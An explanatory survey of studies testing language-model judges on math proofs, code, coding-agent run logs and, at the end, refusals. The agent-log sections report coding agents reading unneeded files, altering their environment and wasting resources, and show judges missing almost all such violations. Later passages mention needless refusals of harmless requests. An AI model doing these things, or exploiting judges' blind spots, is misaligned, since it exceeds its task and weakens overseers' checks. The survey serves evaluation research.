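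### Matching a final answer to a reference

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, collected 400 short-answer problems from olympiads, which are mathematics competitions for school students. Comparing text is not enough to mark the answers, because "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same answer. The team therefore prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in each solution and compare it with the reference.

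This judge agreed with human grades on 98.9% of 800 solutions. It passed one of the 275 solutions that people had marked wrong and failed eight of the 525 that they had marked right. The researchers had reworded some problems to give each a clear short answer, which makes matching easier. A judge may do worse on questions whose answers are long or open to interpretation.

### Judging a final answer without a reference

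Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied whether a model's written working helps a reader notice that its answer is wrong. They took 40 competition problems from MATH500, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Three small judges (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 19 undergraduates decided whether the answers were correct. The table shows how often they were right, in percent.

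| | Answer only | Answer only, judge reasons first | Answer and working | Answer and working, judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three judges | 55.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 90.8 |
| Students | 83.6 | – | 80.9 | – |

The 55% score largely reflects how the team chose the questions. They picked equal numbers of answers that judges had assessed correctly and incorrectly when giving an immediate verdict, so a judge working that way was bound to score near 50%. The jump to 85% therefore overstates how much brief reasoning would help on typical questions. The comparison with students is more useful because small judges that reasoned first did about as well as students who had passed a mathematics placement test. The students scored slightly lower when they could see the working.

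Judges appear less reliable on harder problems. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, chose 19 competition problems that GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, solved less than 70% of the time. For each problem they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so about half of the solutions accepted by a random judge would be right. They took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table gives precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right.

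| Judge | Precision without a reference answer | Precision with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 60% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 99.6% |

When Qwen3-30B judged without a reference, two in five of the solutions it accepted had the wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B did much better, although it had written some of the solutions. It accepted only about half of the solutions with right answers, with or without the reference. Its rejections of the others were not necessarily mistakes, because the prompt asked for a judgment of the whole solution and a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

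### Grading olympiad proofs

Luong and colleagues also built IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level proof problems, each graded from 0 to 7 by human experts. They showed judges only the problem and the solution, and asked them to classify the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four categories are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate of the five models, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least accurate, at 44.3%. A version of Gemini Deep Think that had performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO scored only 50.2%, although its grades were closest to the experts' on average.

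Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of these judges, appeared to grade well in another test in the same paper. The team gave it a reference solution and specific grading guidelines for each problem to make a grader called ProofAutoGrader. ProofAutoGrader and experts graded the same 840 solutions, which 14 models had written to 60 problems. Each model's average grade from ProofAutoGrader correlated with its average from the experts at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

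Averaging explains part of the difference, because errors cancel out over the 30 problems behind each average. The 14 models also varied widely, with expert scores from 12% to 84% on the easier problems, so they were easy to rank. Compared with the experts' categories for the 840 solutions, the judge most often confused "incorrect" with "partial". These are worth 0 and 1 point out of 7 on the team's simplified scale, so confusing them hardly changes a model's average. Luong and colleagues recommend using the judge alongside human checks when an individual grade matters.

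### Cheap judges and voting

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used IMO-GradingBench to test whether cheap judges could replace expensive ones. He gave every judge the reference solution and simplified the task to pass or fail, counting 6 points or more as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, the expensive judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts' decision 85.5% and 84.0% of the time. The cheap judges, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed 87.5% and 86.0% of the time. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7.

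The sample is too small to determine which judge is best, but the cheap ones were not much worse. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude Opus 4.7. Grayzel then ran only the cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs and compared two ways of combining them. The two error rates in the table follow from his figures for precision and the share of good proofs accepted.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Precision | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
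|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 82% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 64% | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 74% | 16% | 9% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 86% | 7% | 22% |
| Fail every proof | 65.9% | – | 0% | 100% |

The better judges have similar agreement figures but make very different errors. Requiring all three to pass a proof cuts false acceptances by more than half compared with a majority vote, but it also rejects more than a fifth of the good proofs. Majority voting did no better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. Grayzel had noticed the advantage of unanimity while analysing the data, so he tested it again on 600 proofs he had not yet used. Unanimity again gave the highest precision, though not the best overall agreement.

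These results depend on the judge having a reference solution. Grayzel cites work by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without one were about 10% less accurate than the best models, and he suggests that the reference makes up for what a weaker judge can't work out itself. The reference helps less in some other tests. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a marking guide raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 74% to 80% on 429 competition proofs with expert marks, but lowered it from 46% to 44% on another 204 proofs.

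### Forty-eight wrong proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues ran into the limits of automated proof grading in their own research. They were comparing methods of generating many proofs and selecting the best one, and wanted a judge to give faster feedback. They used different methods with GPT-OSS to generate 24 candidate proofs for each of problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which are among its hardest. GPT-5 with high reasoning then judged all 48 proofs.

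All 48 proofs contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. The paper reports GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. Because none of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The model that wrote the proofs was considerably weaker than GPT-5, so GPT-5's errors can't be explained by the author being more capable.

Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts on each proof solved the problem. If GPT-5 had accepted each wrong proof at random 15% of the time, a majority of five would have accepted only about one of the 48. So it probably misjudged the same proofs repeatedly, and voting can't correct an error that appears in most of the verdicts.

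A single dissenting verdict can still be useful, because in separate tests at least one of several judgments often identified the mistake. The team had GPT-OSS-120B compare its own judgments of a proof and choose the best one. On the 204 proofs, this raised its precision from 46% to 54% but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 99% to 91%.

### Why accepted proofs can still be mostly wrong

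The result matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose 1 candidate in 20 is right, the judge accepts every right one, and it accepts wrong ones at the rate in the GPT-5 test, 7 in 48. Among 1,000 candidates:

- 50 are right, and the judge accepts all of them.
- 950 are wrong, and the judge accepts 950 × 7/48, or about 139.
- Of the 189 accepted proofs, 50 are right, which is about 26%.

The judge is 86% accurate on this pool, but nearly three quarters of the proofs it accepts are wrong. If half of the candidates were correct, 87% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. When only 1 in 20 candidates is correct, the judge could accept no more than about 1 in every 170 wrong proofs if 90% of its accepted proofs are to be correct.

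The 95% confidence interval for the 7 in 48 runs from about 7% to 27%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the proofs address only two problems. Even at a false acceptance rate of 7%, only about 42% of the accepted proofs would be correct. Under Grayzel's unanimous rule the share would be about 37%, because the rule also rejects some correct proofs. If the judge that matched final answers to a reference were given such a pool, about 93% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

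Correct proofs are scarce in some settings where people want to use judges. In one set of 204 proofs, mostly from 2025 competitions, at most about a sixth were correct. With its standard prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted almost all of the correct proofs, but more than half of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

### University and research mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on university mathematics. Five models each tried to solve 272 problems in ten subjects, such as analysis, probability and graph theory. Forty-eight experts, all with at least PhD-level coursework, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. Seven judges then graded the same proofs.

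Several judges scored proofs too high. Their average scores exceeded the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. With 0.9 as the pass mark, Llama failed 9.8% of the proofs and the experts failed 32.3%, so Llama must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro may have had an advantage over the other judges because it drafted the grading rubrics, although the experts revised its drafts.

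The share of correct proofs also varied greatly by subject. Experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs on differential equations but only 27.3% of its combinatorics proofs (combinatorics is the mathematics of counting and arrangement). They passed 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's combinatorics proofs. A judge with the same error rates in both subjects would be much less trustworthy in combinatorics, for the reason given in the worked example.

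*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) took lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem, from recent preprints and added the definitions needed to understand each one. In the first round, in September 2025, models tried to prove about 240 lemmas, and judges accepted between 7% and 12% of the proofs. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs. They upheld 83% of those that GPT-5 had written and accepted, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

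Each percentage is based on only 10 to 20 proofs, and each model judged its own work. The experts reviewed only proofs the judges had accepted, so the study doesn't show how many good proofs the judges rejected. Peyronnet and colleagues expect newer judges to be at least as reliable, but people had not yet checked the later rounds.

In those later rounds, the results depended heavily on the choice of judge. In spring 2026, three judges assessed the same 120 proofs by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself accepted 49, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 therefore disagreed on at least 30 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time. A research group would report that GPT-5.5 could prove 66% of the lemmas if it used Gemini 3.1 as the judge, but 41% if it used GPT-5.5.

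### Errors that judges miss

Judges can give too much credit to proofs that look complete. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a judge based on o3 that uses a marking scheme. It sometimes gave high scores to solutions that had all the expected parts but a false central claim. In one such solution, o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and wrongly concluded that a whole range of values always satisfied the problem's constraint. ProofGrader scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. It made errors on 28.9% of the solutions written by o3 and 23.3% of those written by Gemini, which suggests that a judge may be less accurate on proofs from its own model.

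Judges also accept incomplete proofs that start well. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a GPT-OSS-120B judge and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 17 proofs, and the researchers' manual check found that GPT-5.4 was right on 13. In 10 of those 13, GPT-OSS-120B had accepted a wrong proof, often one that used a promising strategy but left out part of the argument. The check can't reveal errors that both models made. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tests proof checking in a lightly formal notation, also reports that every model's accuracy fell when only the incorrect proofs counted.

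Some judges may be relying on style. Mahdavi and colleagues examined a test set of 292 proofs whose human labels are an estimated 90.4% accurate. They wrote a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained a line of three dashes and its problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs tended to separate sections with dashes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4%, so stronger judges must be using more than such cues, but the cues may still account for part of any score on this set.

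Training a judge on graded proofs can have a similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to match human verdicts, and its precision on the 204 competition proofs rose from 23% to 54%. On the 19 problems with final answers, it rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the margin of error. They think the model learned to notice missing justifications rather than to recognise false mathematics.

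### Where judges are stricter than experts

Judges can also reject proofs that experts would accept. ProofAutoGrader sometimes graded correct solutions too harshly when they took an unusual route. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, the GPT-OSS-120B judge rejected a valid proof on the grounds that an analogy in the proof needed a more explicit statement.

Asking for a separate verdict on each step makes this worse, since one unnecessary objection fails the whole proof. In the February 2026 round of LemmaBench, GPT-5 accepted 106 of its own 358 proofs when it judged each as a whole, but only 55 when every step had to pass. Peyronnet and colleagues found that the step-by-step judge tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. Mahdavi and colleagues saw the same effect on the 429 competition proofs. Judging each step raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 74% to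 89%, but reduced the share of correct proofs it accepted from 79% to 36%.

The prompt can make the same model lenient or strict. When GPT-OSS-120B was prompted to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7, it accepted 99% of the correct proofs in the set of 204, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. When it was prompted to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified, that share rose to 94%, but it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs.

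### How far experts agree with each other

Experts don't always agree on a proof either. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), people and a language-model judge graded proofs for 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory. Cohen's kappa between pairs of human graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, so some pairs agreed only moderately. The judge and the people disagreed most on long-winded proofs and nearly complete ones. With so few problems, the kappas are imprecise, but they show that a judge that disagrees with one expert isn't always wrong.

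Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and added errors that should lose a certain number of points. This gave them 48 solutions, a different set from the 48 that GPT-5 judged. Two annotators independently graded each solution from 0 to 7. Their grades matched exactly 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76.

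The team tested 20 language models on these solutions, and none agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Their method improved the results by having the model write a defence of each possible grade, then repeatedly rate how fair those defences are, with more attempts spent on the most plausible grades. Its agreement with experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's, and its grading errors were 14% smaller. Planted errors let the researchers control what the judge has to find, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make on their own, because the rest of each proof comes from a correct solution.

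## Can judges tell whether code works and what a coding agent did?

Unlike a proof, code can be run, and test cases settle most questions about whether a program gives the right output. Researchers can therefore easily check a judge's verdict on correctness. But tests don't show whether developers would want the code, which depends on how readable it is, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether a maintainer would merge it. They also don't show everything a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) did while it worked, such as changing files it had no reason to touch.

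Judges are best at telling whether code is correct. In 2025, the strongest reasoning models picked the working program from a pair about 80% of the time without running either one. They were much worse at predicting which code a developer would choose. Judges of agent runs can agree with people on more than 90% of runs while missing every violation.

### Judging correctness without running the code

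Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers from programming contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The benchmark has three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge picks the correct program of two.
- In code repair, the judge also sees a broken program with its error message, and picks the fix that works.
- In test generation, the judge sees two test cases, each an input with a predicted output, and picks the one with the correct output.

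Existing tests and stored outputs supplied the labels. The general-purpose models wrote their own answer before choosing and could not call a tie, while the models trained as judges used their developers' own prompts. The team showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50%. These are some of the 26 judges' scores, in percent:

| Judge | Reasoning model? | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
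|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-14B (trained as a judge) | No | 59.1 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| Self-Taught-70B (trained as a judge) | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

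Reasoning mattered more than size or special training. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, beat a judge almost nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically for judging. Special training didn't help reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained further to judge, averaged 62.6%, compared with 67.7% for the model it was built from.

Most judges did worst on test generation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it is less common in training data and gives the judge less information, only the problem statement and two short test cases. The judge must also calculate the exact output for a particular input, so a small mistake can cause a wrong verdict.

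Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect at judging the coding pairs in JudgeBench, but GPT-4o wrote those pairs. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model wrote the code in CodeJudgeBench, where twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger programmer probably makes subtler mistakes. It also fails on harder problems, and only problems it sometimes fails can yield a pair of good and bad answers.

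This is a problem for developers who use a judge to choose among several attempts by a strong model. In a separate test, the team sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but 42% on its own. No judge exceeded 44% on Gemini's programs.

### Answer order, comments and scoring scales

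Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate in code generation when the correct answer came first, but in code repair when it came second, so developers can't correct for the bias by measuring it on one task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

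Comments had a smaller effect. Removing them from the programs lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, and showing the judge the writer's whole response, including any explanation, raised it to 71.4%. Jiang and colleagues call the drop significant, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better without comments.

Judges also did worse when they scored each program separately from 1 to 5, and they gave both programs the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied in the rest. Breaking its ties at random would make it right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. These tests always include one program that works, so they don't show how often a judge would pass a broken program it saw alone, which is what matters when a team uses a judge to approve code.

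*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges in software engineering, reports that earlier studies of code also found judges to be sensitive to the model, task format and prompt.

### Why tests are an imperfect ground truth

A test suite checks only the inputs its writers thought of, so a program can pass and still fail on others. Tests can also reject working code, for example when a problem has several valid outputs and the suite stores only one. Because of these errors, a benchmark that pairs a passing program with a failing one can include pairs in which both programs work or neither does.

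These errors can't explain most of the judges' mistakes. If 10% of the pairs had this flaw, a perfect judge would get half of them right by chance and score 95%, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82%. The errors could matter more among the pairs that Jiang and colleagues call hard, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% in code generation. They defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair right, so any mislabelled pairs would tend to end up in that group.

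People and judges make different errors when they read code instead of running it. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) asked agents to reproduce code from language-modelling research and compared grades from unit tests, a judge and four human annotators. The judge had a reference solution and sometimes rejected correct code that took a different approach. The annotators often accepted unfamiliar but plausible code that gave the wrong output. When an annotator and the judge disagreed, the annotator had nearly always accepted the code and the judge had rejected it.

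### Which code developers prefer

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made in real use. They took about 500 pairs from each of three settings:

- code completion, where an editor extension suggests two ways to continue the file
- instructed edits, where the developer selects some code and describes a change
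- chat-based coding, where two models answer the same request on Chatbot Arena

The table shows two percentage scores for each setting. The first covers only pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and guessing scores 50%. The second covers all pairs and appears to be a two-order accuracy, on which guessing scores 25%. Order doesn't affect reward models, so they have a single score, on which guessing scores 50%.

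| Judge | Completion | Instructed edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 / 54.2 | 53.4 / 40.8 | 62.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2 / 51.4 | 53.8 / 41.6 | 65.6 / 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 / 41.0 | 52.0 / 28.6 | 65.2 / 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 / 46.4 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 27.8 |
| Atla Selene 1, 70B (trained as a judge) | 62.0 / 46.0 | 54.4 / 30.4 | 67.4 / 24.4 |
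| Skywork Critic, 70B (trained as a judge) | 63.3 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 32.0 | 61.9 / 51.6 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 60.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| Majority of annotators | 83.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The best judges scored only 6 to 18 points above chance, even on the pairs they judged consistently. They were weakest on instructed edits, where no judge was clearly better than chance. Many verdicts changed with the order of the answers. GPT-5 failed to give a consistent, usable verdict on about 14% of completion pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B on about 58% of chat pairs.

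The last row shows how often the annotators' majority view matched the original developer's choice. The paper puts people 12 to 23 points ahead of the best judge, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it uses the judges' two-order scores. In chat, it compares the annotators' 70.0% with GPT-5 mini's 57.6%. If every inconsistent verdict was a reversal, the best judges would match the developer about 65% of the time on completion, 53% on edits and 64% on chat when shown each pair in only one order.

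The annotators' figures come from only 30 examples per setting. The annotators matched the developer on 25 of 30 completions, a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 93%. For chat, the interval is about 52% to 83%, which includes the best judges' scores. So the evidence that people do better than judges is strongest for completion. In chat, people may not predict a stranger's choice much better than judges do.

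Another problem with the completion data is that the second answer is always the correct one. Developers may accept the first suggestion without reading the second, so the team kept only cases where the developer chose the second, which are more likely to be deliberate choices. GRM-Gemma-2B scored 54.6% when the prompt fitted into its input limit and 100% on the roughly 70 pairs where the prompt was too long and had to be cut. A small model is unlikely to judge that many pairs perfectly after reading only part of each. The most likely explanation is that it returned the same default verdict for every cut prompt, and that this verdict happened to match the label. Its overall score of 60.8%, the highest in the completion column for all pairs, is therefore probably too high.

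### What judges and developers value

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria on which two pieces of code can differ, such as clarity or error handling. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. The team then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared how much weight developers and judges gave each criterion.

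Judges and developers gave significantly different weights to eight criteria. On completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was logically sound and less to whether it was clear and explicit. In one example, two completions began a function that counts how long a stock price has stayed at or below its current level. The developer chose the one that treated the first day's value as a separate case. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the other, more compact one.

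Judges also undervalued clarity in edits. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a judge can check the logic from the code it sees, but clarity may depend on a team's conventions, which it usually doesn't see. In chat, judges gave more credit than developers did for explaining the code, and less for detail specific to the user's problem. The analysis relies on another model, GPT-5.1, to score the criteria. Its scores were similar when the researchers repeated the process (a correlation of 0.91), but that doesn't show they were right.

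Judges don't agree closely with each other on code quality either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites work by Chou, who measured agreement between judges at 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical scoring. The attitude set by the prompt also strongly affected the scores.

### Checking what an agent did

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, looked for 11 kinds of unwanted behaviour by coding agents. A program can detect seven of them, for example by comparing the files before and after a run. A language-model judge checks the other four by reading the log of the run. It decides whether the agent:

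- read the files it needed and no others
- followed the instructions
- made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages
- wasted computing resources, for example by repeating a failing command

Three annotators labeled 200 runs to test the judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with their majority vote, followed by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | File reading | Instruction following | Environment integrity | Resource use |
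|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% / 0.85 | 72.0% / 0.37 | 92.5% / −0.01 | 93.5% / −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% / 0.08 | 68.5% / −0.12 | 98.0% / −0.01 | 98.0% / −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% / −0.01 | 70.5% / −0.03 | 74.0% / −0.01 | 48.0% / 0.01 |

Do and colleagues conclude that judges agree strongly with people on everything except instruction following. The kappas support this only for Gemini 3 Flash on file reading. About 85% of the runs had the same file-reading label, so a judge that always gave that label would have agreed with people as often as Claude and DeepSeek did.

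The figures for environment integrity and resource use look good because violations were rare. The number of runs flagged can be worked out from the agreement rates and kappas. For environment integrity, the only counts that fit all three judges are one run out of 200 flagged by the annotators, 14 by Gemini, 3 by Claude and 51 by DeepSeek. No judge flagged the run the annotators did. For resource use, the annotators flagged three runs. Gemini and Claude caught none of them, and DeepSeek caught two by flagging more than half of all runs. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators 99.5% of the time on environment integrity and 98.5% on resource use.

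Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations. Rarity does lower kappa, but if Claude had flagged even one of the same runs as the annotators, its kappa would have been above 0.3. One possible cause is that the annotators and the judge had different instructions. The annotators had to leave out most changes to files, which other measures already covered, and ignore anything without explicit evidence in the log, but the judge's prompt had no such exceptions.

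This matters because the study's main results came from Gemini 3 Flash. It reported environment violations in 53% of one agent's runs on tasks that involved running or testing code. Such rates may be far too high, because the annotators agreed with none of its 14 flags in the sample of 200. The sample also contained only one real violation, too few to measure how many the judge misses.

On instruction following, which was more evenly balanced, the best judge matched the annotators on 72% of runs. For comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that two people agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed a task on a phone.

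Judges seem to do better when the question is narrow. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled the purpose of each step, such as reading a file or searching for one, and the stage at which a failed run went wrong. Three annotators checked 200 runs and mostly agreed with its labels. Only one annotator read each run, so the study doesn't show how often two people would have agreed with each other.

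### Planting faults in good runs

Researchers can make up for the shortage of real violations by adding faults to runs that went well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how easily the results can mislead. In that study, a judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs that contained them, but it flagged the original, fault-free versions just as often.

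Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that the judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags. When the fault changed the outcome of the task, the judge flagged 84% of the runs, 39 percentage points more than for clean runs. When the fault did not change the outcome, the judge flagged 45%, only 5 points more than for clean runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites the 45% as the rate at which judges catch defects behind a correct answer, but the judge would have raised nearly all of those flags without the defect.

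The distinction also matters for correcting a judge's results. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, argues that developers should use a judge's measured miss rate to adjust the quality figures they report. This correction works only if they also measure the judge's false alarms.

### Why a long record is harder to judge than a short function

When a judge has to decide whether an agent fixed a bug without changing anything else, the difficulties build up as the judge goes through the record of the agent's work.

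1. The judge needs to see the relevant part. A short function fits into its prompt, but a project and its logs may not, so developers have to choose what to leave out. If they leave out the command that caused the damage, the judge can't find it.
2. The judge has to notice that command among hundreds of others. Do and colleagues found that judges and people disagreed mostly on runs with exceptionally long logs. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists two more risks: a judge may prefer a longer run even if the extra steps add nothing, and it may not notice that the agent passed the wrong value to a tool.
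3. It has to work out what the command meant at that point. Deleting a file is harmless if the agent created it a minute earlier, and a later command may restore a file that mattered. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes this point about agents that operate a computer, where each step depends on the path so far.
4. It has to combine everything into one verdict. An agent that meets nine requirements and breaks the tenth has failed, so a single oversight can make the verdict wrong.

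A judge's errors can add up over many steps. If a judge reads each step correctly 99% of the time, it reads all 10 steps of a short function correctly about 90% of the time, but all 200 steps of an agent run only about 13% of the time. These figures overstate the problem because many misread steps don't affect the verdict, but the chance of a misreading that does affect it still grows with length.

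### Grading research code in small pieces

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make long submissions easier to judge by splitting the grading into small questions. They asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, then graded the results against 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements written with the papers' authors. For each requirement, the judge sees the paper, the requirement and the submitted files. If the files don't fit in its context window, the judge first ranks them by relevance and sees only the top ten.

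The team also ran each submission on a clean machine before grading, because they considered it infeasible to fully verify code without running it. A cheaper version of the benchmark skips this step and grades only the code. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. Judge error doesn't explain all of the difference, since an agent can write sound code and then fail to run it properly.

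To test the judge, people graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The table gives the judge's accuracy per requirement and its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of satisfied requirements that the judge passed.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.48 | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | $120 |
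| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

Reasoning models again did better, and o3-mini was almost as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. Starace and colleagues used o3-mini for their main results and call it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though it got about one requirement in six wrong.

That error rate can't apply evenly to the agents' own submissions, whose average scores ranged from 2.6% to 21.0%. If the judge had wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements, the weakest agent would have scored higher than 2.6%. Many unmet requirements were probably easy for the judge to mark as failed, because the agents often stopped early, and a submission without a script to reproduce its results automatically received zero for every requirement that depended on running the code. The judge's accuracy on more complete submissions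 matters more as agents improve. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert, and they hadn't tested it on submissions designed to fool it.

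## Can judges tell harmful answers from safe ones, and proper refusals from needless ones?

Tests can usually settle whether a program works, but nothing comparable settles whether an answer is safe. "Safety judging" also covers three separate judgments:

- whether the model refused the request
- whether it should have refused
- how harmful its answer is

Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a computer, and the model declines because of the word "kill". The refusal is needless, but the answer does no harm. Another model may respond to a dangerous request by apologizing and then supplying what the user asked for. Despite the apology, it did not refuse when it should have, and the harm depends on what the answer contains.

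Judges detect refusals about as well as people do. They agree much less on whether a request deserved a refusal, because that depends on the policy applied. In one large study of answers to hostile prompts, four specialised judges were little better than chance at identifying harmful answers.

### Did the model refuse?

*XSTest* (2023) tests for needless refusals by asking harmless questions that contain alarming words. It used human annotators to label every answer because refusals take many forms, which vary by model. The annotators agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of cases, depending on which model answered.

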